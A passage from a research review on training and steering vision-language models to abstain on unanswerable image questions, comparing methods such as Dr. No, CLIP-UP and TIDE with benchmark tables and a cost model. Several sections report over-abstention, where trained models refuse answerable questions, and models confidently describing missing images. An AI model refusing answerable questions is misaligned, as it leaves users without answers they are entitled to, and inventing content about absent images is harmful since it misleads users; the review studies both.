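LVLM-LP did much worse at explaining its abstentions. When its classifier predicts that a question is unanswerable, it inserts a fixed apology ending in "because" and lets the model finish the sentence. When asked for the number on a distant billboard, the 3B model completed the sentence by saying there was no billboard. Rep2Act's response correctly said the billboard was too far away and out of focus to read. On a stricter measure that required right answers and correct explanations of what was missing, LVLM-LP scored 26%,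 below the original model's 30%.

He and Chen had first tried to use the signal more directly, by adding a loss that pulled each question's score along the answerability direction towards the score it got when the prompt asked about answerability. This failed, raising correct decisions only from 76.67% to 77.33%, or two questions. The researchers point out that the loss depends on an internal score, not on whether the model picks the right letter. They also found that changing the prompt moved the average hidden state in the final layer only 10.33 units along the answerability direction, but 91.09 units at right angles to it. The prompt therefore changes much more than the answerability score. Another likely reason for the failure is that the scores already separated the questions well before training, which left little for the loss to improve.

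### Dr. No: steering a few features

Hasanov and colleagues change the hidden states directly and leave the model's weights alone. Their method, Dr. No, relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each hidden state h from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + b.

Each direction d_j is called a feature, the number a_j is its activation, and b is a constant. For LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, the main model in the study, the autoencoder has 32,768 features per layer. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours.

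To find features linked to abstention, the researchers took 5,000 answerable questions about everyday photographs from the GQA dataset and made 20,000 unanswerable versions by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise, or removing the correct option. Every question included the option "Unanswerable". They kept only the answerable questions the model got right and the unanswerable ones for which it chose "Unanswerable", then looked for features whose activations differed most between the two groups.

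The best feature in layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.998 on these examples, but the filtering left only unanswerable examples where the model was about to choose "Unanswerable". The feature may therefore represent that upcoming choice and not the missing evidence. He and Chen's probe, by contrast, detected a signal in questions that the model went on to answer.

Dr. No uses the top three abstention features and the top three features linked to answering, which the paper calls commitment features. It adds up the directions of the abstention features, subtracts those of the commitment features, and multiplies the result by a strength α to get a steering vector v. While the model processes the prompt, the system adds g · v to the hidden state of every token in one layer, where

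g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − τ)/T)).

Here u is the average activation of the abstention features at the last prompt token. The threshold τ is halfway between the average values of u for the abstention and answered GQA examples, and T is a quarter of the distance between those averages. The gate g is therefore 0.88 for a typical abstention example and 0.12 for a typical answered one. The gate protects answerable questions, but it also means that the method mainly amplifies an existing signal.

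The table compares Dr. No with an abstention prompt, four confidence scores based on the model's output, and a simpler steering method that uses the ordinary hidden states. The first three result columns are for UNK-VQA, and the others give dual accuracy on the three parts of MM-UPD, the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues. All values are percentages.

| Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean | Correct option missing | Options don't fit question | Image doesn't fit question |
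|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Token log-probability | 31.1 | 44.8 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| P(True) | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 29.7 | 47.4 | 36.5 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| Stated confidence | 29.2 | 48.4 | 36.4 | 25.7 | 39.7 | 54.7 |
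| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

On UNK-VQA, where the abstention prompt made the model refuse almost everything, Dr. No gained 17.1 points on the unanswerable questions and lost 6.0 on the answerable ones. Part of this change comes from abstaining more often. Randomly replacing a quarter of the original model's answers with abstentions would have given about the same score as Dr. No on unanswerable questions (50.3%) and 27.9% on answerable ones. Dr. No scored 31.5% on the answerable questions, so its abstentions were only slightly better targeted than random ones.

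The features have a causal effect, since steering with random features gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6%. Raising the abstention features alone gave 38.2%, so suppressing the commitment features adds little.

There is less evidence that the autoencoder is needed. Steering with a direction taken from the ordinary hidden states reached 38.2%, within Dr. No's 95% confidence interval of 38.0 to 39.5%. Adding a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option reached 38.0% with the setting that did best on the test questions, but 36.3% with the setting chosen in advance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, in the text-only model Gemma 2, probes on the full hidden states detected answerability better than autoencoder features when the training and test questions came from the same domain.

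On MM-UPD, Dr. No was best when the image didn't fit the question, but a threshold on token probability did much better when the correct option was missing, and better on average (48.1% against 44.4%). In the missing-option case, the image still settles the question, so there is no lack of visual evidence to detect. The model has no good option to choose, and its token probabilities may reflect that. Combining Dr. No with the abstention prompt raised its average to 49.2%, within the margin of error of the token-probability method.

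### CLIP-UP: adding a signal from outside

Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, supply the model with a measure of how well the image and text match, instead of looking for one inside it. They use a version of the image-matching model CLIP. For a multiple-choice question, the method works like this:

1. CLIP turns the image into one vector, and the question followed by each option into another.
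2. The system multiplies each text vector by the image vector, number by number. Adding up the resulting numbers would give CLIP's usual similarity score, but the system keeps them separate because they contain more detail.
3. A trained linear layer converts these products into a single vector in the language model's format.
4. The language model receives that vector along with the image and question.

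An open-ended question has no options, so the system compares the image only with the question. In the basic version, training changes only the linear layer. It learns from matched answerable and unanswerable questions, with "I cannot answer" as the target for the unanswerable ones. Another version also feeds the CLIP products into LoRA adapters.

Vardi and colleagues argue that typical VLMs lack this information because they take detailed patch vectors from an earlier layer of their image encoder rather than its overall summary of the image, and don't use CLIP's text vectors.

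The next table gives percentages averaged over the three parts of MM-UPD. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly under every rotation of the options, which is stricter than the usual test.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B: answerable | Unanswerable | Dual | InternVL3-8B: answerable | Unanswerable | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 66.3 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 86.3 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
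| Instruction to abstain | 65.9 | 43.6 | 31.4 | 86.4 | 80.2 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 62.6 | 76.7 | 50.3 | 86.3 | 82.1 | 71.6 |
| CLIP-UP, vector only | 59.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 84.1 | 91.0 | 77.6 |
| CLIP-UP with adapters | 60.7 | 83.3 | 53.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 79.2 |

The instruction to abstain had an unrealistic advantage because its wording depended on the kind of unanswerable question in each part of the test, but CLIP-UP still had higher dual accuracy.

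The CLIP signal explains only a small part of the gain. When the researchers trained one vector to use for every question, LLaVA-1.5 reached 45.3% dual accuracy, compared with 4.9% for the plain question and 51.2% with the CLIP signal. A constant vector contains no information about any particular image, so the model must have been using information it already had. Vardi and colleagues also suggest this explanation, and it fits He and Chen's finding that the answerability signal is present but unused. It also fits their finding that two of MM-UPD's three kinds of unanswerable question are recognisable from the text alone.

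The outside signal from CLIP was also a poor basis, on its own, for deciding whether to answer. In the supplement to *CLIP-UP*, a simple classifier using only the CLIP products accepted 46% of the answerable questions, and dual accuracy fell to 25.3%. Kim and colleagues found that plain CLIP similarity had an AUROC of only 0.543 on UNK-VQA.

Open-ended questions were harder. On RGQA, a set of such questions, the vector alone cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on answerable questions from 68.4% to 39.7%. InternVL3-8B lost less than three points, but its dual accuracy was 38.4%, slightly below the 39.8% from ordinary fine-tuning. The version with adapters gave InternVL3-8B its highest dual accuracy, 42.9%.

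CLIP-UP also performs poorly when the question fits the image but asks for a detail that can't be determined from it. On photographs from TUBench, where small changes to the wording make questions unanswerable, InternVL3-8B with adapters abstained on only 5.2% of the unanswerable questions. The vector alone made LLaVA-1.5 abstain on 74.8%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 73.2% to 44.8%. A match score would probably have the same problem with the medicine bottle, because a question about the expiry date matches a photograph of the bottle well, whichever side faces the camera.

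### Choosing between them

| | Rep2Act | Dr. No | CLIP-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Hidden states, token scores and trainable adapters | Hidden states and a sparse autoencoder for that model | A way to insert a vector and train through the model |
| Preparation | Training on 4,632 examples | A search for features using 25,000 questions, with no training of the model | About 1,400 multiple-choice questions and 23 minutes of training for LLaVA-1.5 |
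| Cost in use | Reasoning text before each answer | About 1% more time and 0.5 GiB of memory | 16% more time per token for the vector-only version |
| Best results | Missing detail in ordinary photographs | Images that don't fit the question | Mismatched images or options |
| Weaker results | Counting, for the 3B model | Missing correct options | Fine details and logical reasoning |

All three methods need access to the model's internals, so for closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, only the developer could use them. For open models, Dr. No is the easiest to try if someone has already published a suitable autoencoder. Without one, steering with ordinary hidden states works nearly as well on UNK-VQA. CLIP-UP suits multiple-choice systems and obvious mismatches between question and image. Rep2Act has the most relevant evidence for a blind user's question about a sharp photograph that lacks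 one detail. Its 3B version abstained on 95% of the unanswerable questions about text and symbols, up from 19% for the original model, and on 75% of those about counting, up from none.

A signal of answerability also estimates only u, the probability that the image supports an answer. Chow's calculation requires a as well, the probability that the model would then get it right. When the small print on a medicine bottle is legible but the model tends to misread it, Rep2Act will probably answer, and the answer may well be wrong. A system that must avoid wrong answers to answerable questions, as well as answers to unanswerable ones, still needs a confidence score for its answers.

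## Training models to abstain

Thresholds and added signals are applied to models whose training did little to encourage abstention. After testing prompts and verifiers, Madhusudhan and colleagues concluded that effective abstention requires training models specifically to abstain. Several groups have tried this, mostly on open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

### What the standard loss leaves out

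As Ahmed and colleagues showed, ignoring the image raises the lowest possible training loss only by I(A; V | Q), the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow, the rest are green, and every photograph shows the colour clearly. A model that uses the photographs can reach a loss of zero. The best model that ignores them gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is

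−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

If 99% of the bananas are yellow, ignoring the photograph adds only 0.08 bits to the loss. But if the question asks for an expiry date and 1,000 dates are equally common, ignoring the photograph adds about 10 bits. The loss therefore pushes a model much harder to read expiry dates than to look at bananas.

Even the pressure to read dates doesn't teach abstention if every training photograph shows one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that, when the image is missing, the model behaves as if it had filled in a likely image v for the question q:

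p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q),

where the sum runs over possible images and p̂(v | q) is how likely each one is, judging by the training data. Images often enter such collections because they show something noteworthy, so the filled-in scan would tend to show a disease. That would fit the alarming diagnoses that Gemini 3 Pro gave for missing medical images. However, this step is an assumption about how models generalise, and it doesn't follow from the loss.

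In one experiment that supports the general account, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4% after fine-tuning only on questions with their correct images. Some of that rise may come from learning to reply in a few words, because instructing the original model to answer directly raised the rate to 89.9%.

### TIDE: the same question with four images

Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the model to distinguish the right image from wrong ones. In the theoretical version, an image's score is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the right answer a, compared with a blank image:

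s(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank).

The loss compares the right image v₀ with several wrong ones:

−log [exp s(v₀) / Σ exp s(v_k)],

where the sum covers all the candidates, including v₀. With five candidates, a model that ignores images gives them all the same score, so its loss is log 5, or about 1.61. If the right image scores 2 higher than each of the others, the loss falls to 0.43. The paper proves that no model that ignores its images can minimise the sum of this loss and the standard one, provided the images add some information about the answers.

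The theorem doesn't cover the contrast the researchers used, which compares a vector for the question with vectors for five candidate images and never uses the answer. When they trained the theorem's own contrast as a diagnostic, mirages stayed near their starting level. The formula suggests this happened because the blank-image term is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so the loss still doesn't affect how the model responds to a blank image.

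The second stage fills that gap by pairing each training question with four images: its own, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same domain (such as another patient's scan), and an unrelated one from another domain. The model is trained to give the usual answer for the first and to abstain for the other three. The 3,000 training questions give 12,000 examples. This stage trains only small adapters in the language model.

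The researchers tested TIDE on 1,000 new questions in the same four versions. They trained ten open models, some more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. Before training, 45.0–88.2% of responses to blank or wrong images were mirages, depending on the model. After training, 2.9–18.1% were. A language model judged the responses using captions of the images. It labeled more responses as mirages than human annotators did, so the true rates are probably lower.

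The averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the problem remained.

| Image shown | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but from the same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

TIDE almost eliminated mirages for blank images but removed only about a third of them for wrong images from the same domain, where the model can detect the mismatch only by checking the details.

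False abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four runs that differed only in random seed. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions, which suggests that the seeds mainly produced different thresholds for abstaining. A correction after training supports this. Adding a constant to the score of the token that begins an abstention cut one run's false abstentions on development questions from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. When the researchers matched two runs on false abstention, the runs' mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points.

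A separate detector can reject bad images about as well as the trained model, at least for this model. Adding SigLIP, an image-text matching model, to the original Qwen model reduced mirages to 6.0% with 25.8% false abstentions, while TIDE reached 6.0% with 29.2% false abstentions. But the trained model answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the detector, because a detector can only discard answers.

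### Which examples make the difference

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples, using only the second stage. The table gives percentages for 500 development questions.

| Training examples | Mirages: blank | Mirages: same domain | Mirages: unrelated | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
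| Correct images and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| All four versions | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Unanswerable questions about the correct image | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

Training on blank images taught the model to abstain only on blank images. Training on examples that paired the correct image with a faulty question didn't help with missing or mismatched images either. So abstention on one kind of unanswerable question may not carry over to another. Blurred versions of the correct images were an encouraging exception. TIDE's examples did not include them, yet abstention on them by the model trained on all four versions rose from 22.2% to 74.8%.

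The second stage alone, with a pooled mirage rate of 6.1%, did as well as both stages together. The first stage alone raised the mirage rate on the main test from 45.0% to 72.6%. TIDE's success is therefore good evidence for training on counterfactual images, but not for the contrast that the theorem was meant to justify.

The wording of the abstentions made little difference in TIDE, where one sentence for all three bad images worked as well as separate ones. It mattered more in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models (2026)*, which trained a model to decline impossible image edits. When the training targets explained the problem, the model declined 93.0% of the impossible edits and completed 74.3% of the possible ones. When the targets were generic refusals, it declined 80.1% and completed 66.3%. The largest drop was on mazes, where the rate of correct refusals fell from 96.0% to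 41.3%. Practice in explaining the problem may help more with mazes because the model has to work through them, while a blank image is obvious at a glance. The comparison rests on a single training run with generic refusals.

### Supervised and preference training

TIDE's second stage is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce target responses. Preference training instead uses pairs of responses to the same question, here an abstention y₊ and an attempted answer y₋. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

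−log σ(β [log (π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log (π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and falls as the abstention gains probability relative to the attempted answer. Two variants do not compare against the starting model. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, and SimPO compares the average log-probability per token.

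Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried all four methods in *MoHoBench*. They trained on 5,000 pairs about unanswerable questions and added 5,000 general pairs to prevent too much or too little abstention. The next table gives the results for two of the three models on 1,320 unanswerable questions. A language model rated the stated reasons for abstaining on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 meant that the response gave no real explanation.

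| Training | InternVL2.5-8B: abstained | Quality of reasons | InternVL2.5-2B: abstained | Quality of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 5.1 | 14.3% | 6.5 |
| Supervised | 95.7% | 3.3 | 98.7% | 3.6 |
| DPO | 96.9% | 4.9 | 89.5% | 6.8 |
| SimPO | Not reported | Not reported | 83.0% | 5.1 |
| ORPO | 96.7% | 3.6 | 96.9% | 4.3 |

A model that always abstained would score 100% on this test, because none of the questions were answerable. The main check for such over-abstention was accuracy on the MMMU exam questions, which fell by less than two percentage points for these two models. In a second experiment, with training images from only one of the two sources, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MMMU score fell from 50.9% to 17.0% after DPO. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but refusing many of the exam questions could have caused it.

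MoHoBench's choice of questions is also debatable. About a third call for subjective or philosophical judgements, such as whether a scene "evokes a sense of the interconnectedness of all living beings". A user who asks such a question may well want an opinion, so training a model to withhold one isn't clearly an improvement.

When Suresh and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two newer InternVL models, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO again raised abstention, to 84–95%. Abstention after DPO ranged from 31% to 89%, and SimPO changed it little. Many of the new abstentions were only partial, and up to a third of one ORPO model's responses combined refusal language with an attempted answer. None of the trained models refused the request "Explain what is in the image", but that is about the easiest request a VLM can get, so it doesn't show whether they would still answer a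 hard question about a visible detail.

### Questions that are only partly answerable

Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, tested answerable questions directly. Their benchmark, KoNA, also includes compound questions, such as a request for both the shape of a spice jar and the brand on its illegible label. A correct response gives the jar's shape and abstains only on the brand. KoNA has five categories, including harmful requests. The most relevant here covers details that can't be seen, such as those that are hidden or blurred.

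The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 1,200 examples, of which 1,000 were compound questions and 100 were fully answerable. They then used another 100 examples for reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several responses to a question, gives each a reward, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A response earned 1 if it handled the unanswerable part correctly, minus 0.3 if it got the answerable part wrong, and 0 if it mishandled the unanswerable part.

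The table compares accuracy on compound questions about details that aren't visible with accuracy on fully answerable questions from all categories.

| Training | InternVL3-2B: compound | InternVL3-2B: answerable | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: compound | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 77% | 27% | 73% |
| Supervised, without answerable examples | 90% | 38% | 92% | 53% |
| Supervised, with answerable examples | 88% | 60% | 83% | 64% |
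| Supervised, then GRPO | 88% | 70% | 87% | 71% |

When trained without fully answerable examples, InternVL3-2B lost half its accuracy on answerable questions, even though the compound questions in its training data had answerable parts. Adding 100 fully answerable examples recovered more than half of that loss. GRPO recovered still more, but its data included another 20 answerable examples, which may account for some of the gain.

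A large model can do about as well with instructions alone. When Kim, Jang and Kim told Qwen2.5-VL-72B when to correct a premise, express uncertainty or refuse, its accuracy on the same compound questions rose from 50% to 87%. InternVL3-2B did slightly worse with those instructions than without them, so training has the clearest advantage for small models.

### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can also reward right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns r, and a wrong answer loses λ. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering pays better when

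p > (λ + r) / (1 + λ).

This is Chow's rule with c = λ and d = −r. *TIAR (2026)* points out that the common rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set the threshold at 0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models (2026)* keeps 1 and −1 but makes the abstention reward r adjustable, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. For example, r = 0.3 would set it at 0.65. The reward experiments in this and the next three paragraphs all used text without images.

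However, training may not apply the threshold to each question separately. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a reward of r for a right answer, b for "I don't know" and 0 for an error, which favours answering when the probability of being right, p, is above b/r. On grade-school mathematics, their model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so if r is 1, abstaining gives a higher average reward when b is above about 0.70. In this and six related experiments, comparing the model's average success rate with the threshold predicted fairly well whether it would keep trying to answer or almost stop. But the model nearly always gets some problems right, and updates from hard questions also change responses to easy ones, so a model can learn to abstain on questions that it should answer.

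GRPO can make excessive abstention hard to reverse. Suppose that, out of eight responses to a hard question, six are wrong and two are abstentions. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the average is −0.75, so the update favours abstaining. If all eight responses are abstentions, each earns the average reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. *KARL (2026)* reports that these fixed rewards can cause excessive abstention early in training, followed by an irreversible collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient (2026)* analyses the same danger.

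Training the model's stated confidence is one way to avoid a built-in threshold. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, pool answers to many questions and find the confidence threshold that meets each of several risk limits. They then reward right answers above each threshold and wrong answers below it. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 could earn a reward under a strict limit, where the threshold is 0.9, but a penalty under a loose limit, where it is 0.6. On mathematics, coverage at 5% risk reached 42.4%, compared with 0.8% for a reward that pushed each confidence separately towards 1 or 0. The user can then choose the threshold, but the confidence still estimates only whether the answer is right, and a VLM's right answers would include lucky guesses.

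When training questions are labelled as answerable or unanswerable, the reward can directly target missing evidence. *Abstain-R1 (2026)* gives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if the response correctly identifies the missing information. If someone asked for the date on a medicine bottle and the photo didn't show it, a reward like this would favour "The date isn't on this side" over "I don't know".

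Two studies have trained VLMs with rewards based on the evidence. In *CARGO-VL*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model an image and a retrieved text, either of which could be wrong, and rewarded abstention only when both were. They also set limits of 35% on answers when both sources were wrong and 10% on abstentions when at least one was right. The penalty for each kind of error rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while it is within it. For example, if the model answers 55% of the cases in which both sources are wrong, the penalty increases by 0.05 × (0.55 − 0.35) = 0.01 at that update. The developer thus chooses the error rates, and training adjusts the penalties to try to produce them. When both sources were wrong, 98.2% of the trained model's responses counted as correct, but this measure also accepted answers that matched neither source, so it overstates how often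 the model abstained.

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) rewards the steps that lead to a decision. The model first describes the image, then judges whether the description justifies a conclusion, and a small reward model scores the two steps separately. For example, if the model correctly notes that some capsules have no label but then declares them clearly safe, only the first step earns credit. Trained with this reward, Qwen 3.5 2B abstained much more often on ambiguous images, while its accuracy on clear ones stayed about the same. The test counted an abstention as correct only if the model gave the ambiguity as its reason, so refusing everything would not have helped. All the ambiguous training images had one dangerous interpretation, so it is unclear how far the gain extends to harmless questions about missing details.

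### Reasoning training

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the reward counts only right answers, a model never gets a reward for abstaining, so training encourages guessing, as accuracy scores do. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on text questions and found that reasoning training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

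Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four text-only models on competition mathematics. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote "I don't know" for only 2% of a set of unsolvable problems, although every question invited that reply. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions and rewarded abstention on those, which raised the model's abstention rate to 90%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still abstained on only 1% of the unsolvable problems.

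The retrained Qwen model also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although its new training examples were all mathematical. The researchers see this as generalisation. But they tested no answerable factual questions, so the model may simply have become less likely to answer any factual question.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a text problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. This matches what He and Chen reported for VLMs.

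None of these studies tested whether reasoning training has the same effect with images, and the evidence from VLMs is indirect. Of the 28 models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the reasoning model QVQ-72B-Preview abstained least, on 7.4% of the questions, and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision abstained most, on 55.3%, but those models differ in much more than reasoning. Kim, Jang and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to questions about a detail that wasn't visible. Accuracy fell from 80% to 65% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 58% to 53% for GPT-5, but rose from 47% to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training could have a different effect from this prompt. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a model trained with reinforcement learning answered wrongly with the image and correctly without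 it, but a single case doesn't show how common this is.

A direct test would be to ask the same VLM unanswerable visual questions before and after ordinary reasoning training. If it abstained less often afterward, the training reward would be a more likely cause than reasoning itself. GPT-5 with reasoning gave far fewer confident answers about missing charts than o3, after OpenAI had rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete such tasks.

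## The cost of abstaining too often

Methods that make a model abstain on more unanswerable questions usually make it abstain on some answerable ones too, as TIDE and the MM-AQA verifier did. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is and how many of the users' questions are unanswerable.

### When a filter pays for itself

Suppose users ask 100 questions, of which 20 are unanswerable. The model answers all of them and gets 60 of the 80 answerable ones right, so the other 40 answers are wrong or unsupported. The developer then adds a filter that stops 16 of the 20 answers to unanswerable questions. It also withholds 16 answers to answerable questions, 12 of them right and 4 wrong. Users now get 48 right answers and 20 wrong or unsupported ones.

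The filter removed 20 wrong answers and 12 right ones. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and an abstention scores 0, the filter lowers the total score unless 20c ≥ 12, which means c ≥ 0.6. If each of the 32 abstentions scores −d instead, the condition becomes c ≥ 0.6 + 1.6d. With d = 0.25, c must be at least 1, the value of a right answer.

More generally, let s be the share of unanswerable questions, D the share of those that the filter stops, F the share of answerable questions on which it abstains, and a the model's accuracy on answerable questions. If the withheld answers are as accurate as the rest and abstaining costs nothing, the filter pays when

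c ≥ (1 − s)·F·a / [s·D + (1 − s)·F·(1 − a)].

The share s varies a lot between settings. It was 28.6% in VizWiz. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) judged only 77 of 626 questions (12.3%) from blind and low-vision people unanswerable. Many benchmarks use 50%. The table applies the same filter (D = 0.8, F = 0.2, a = 0.75) to 100 questions with different values of s.

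| Unanswerable questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Lowest c at which the filter pays | Share of abstentions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 5.0 | 3.00 | 100% |
| 5% | 14.3 | 8.8 | 1.63 | 83% |
| 12.3% | 13.2 | 14.2 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 20% | 12.0 | 20.0 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 28.6% | 10.7 | 26.5 | 0.40 | 38% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 42.5 | 0.18 | 20% |

On a balanced benchmark, this filter looks worthwhile even if errors do little harm. In a product where 5% of questions are unanswerable, it is worthwhile only if an error does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and about five in six abstentions are on questions that can be answered from the photograph.

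The share also depends on who decides what is answerable. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, gave 600 VizWiz questions to people experienced in describing images for blind users. These experts answered 99 of the 230 questions the original online workers had labelled unanswerable, and declined 61 of the 370 the workers had labelled answerable. A model that made the same decisions as the experts would lose marks on 160 questions if it were scored against the workers' labels.

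### Abstaining on nearly everything

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing a model only on unanswerable questions can be misleading. The dataset has 1,500 questions about 300 images of things that don't exist. For an image of a mechanical horse, one question is what the horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The researchers told each model to return 5 if it considered the answer uncertain. They then gave the models 1,000 answerable questions about ordinary photographs from VQA v2.

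Without answer options, the open model LLaVA abstained on 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, the highest rate of the four models tested, but it also abstained on 97.2% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate on unanswerable questions, 60%, but it abstained on only 15% of the answerable ones. In the example with 20 unanswerable questions, abstaining at Gemini's rates would be better than always answering from c = 0.6, the same threshold as for the filter, because both have the same ratio of D to F. Abstaining at LLaVA's rates would be better only from about c = 1.5, where never answering also becomes better than always answering.

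The wording of the prompt may explain LLaVA's behaviour. The prompt instructed the model to write just the option number, although there were no options, and the only number in the prompt was 5. When the researchers added four options, LLaVA abstained on at most 4% of questions in any image category and mostly picked the first option. We can learn little from either result about whether LLaVA can judge evidence. The comparison is also easier than it should be for the other models, because the unanswerable questions came with surreal or fictional images and the answerable ones with ordinary photographs. Some of the "unanswerable" questions are also debatable. For example, a reply from Greek myth seems reasonable when the question is how Zeus generates electricity.

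### Answerable questions that look unanswerable

Ordinary answerable questions are a lenient test of false abstention because nothing about them suggests a problem. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds questions that contain a distraction but can still be answered. One kind starts from a false premise. Another describes the wrong scene, such as asking what is on the table "at this formal dinner event" when the photograph shows a beach. In a third kind, the image answers only part of the question. The benchmark has more than 41,000 image-question pairs, including five kinds of unanswerable question.

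The researchers tested 18 models. For answerable questions, the score is the average of accuracy and a judged rating of the response. For unanswerable questions, it is the average of the refusal rate and a rating of the reasons given. The table shows the published scores for open-ended questions, out of 100, averaged across the categories.

| Model | Unanswerable | Answerable despite a distraction |
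|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 52.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 48.3 | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.1 | 45.4 |

Gemma was 20 points better than Qwen on unanswerable questions and 10 points worse on answerable ones. If errors on both kinds of question matter equally, Qwen is the better choice when fewer than about a third of the questions are unanswerable, as in both VizWiz and the 2026 diary study.

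The low scores of the last two models are harder to interpret. Excessive caution would lower scores in the second column but raise those in the first, and both are low. Claude scored 88 on yes/no questions with a misleading premise but only 22 on open-ended ones, so the response format or the judging may have had a large effect. The labels may also favour some models, since the researchers kept a question only if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 agreed on whether it was answerable, and then tested all three.

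MMOOC also shows that the questions a developer checks may not reveal false abstention. After supervised fine-tuning on the task, the accuracy of three small models on MMOOC's answerable questions went from 76% to 90%, from 82% to 84%, and from 82% to 80%, but all three lost between 3.7 and 5.2 points on MMStar, a general test of visual ability. The published scores don't separate new refusals from new mistakes, so abstention may account for only part of that loss. A prompt that encouraged refusal had a more obvious drawback for Qwen3-VL-8B. It raised the model's scores on unanswerable questions but lowered them on answerable ones. Prompting the model to reason step by step balanced the two better.

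### Wrong and withheld answers in daily use

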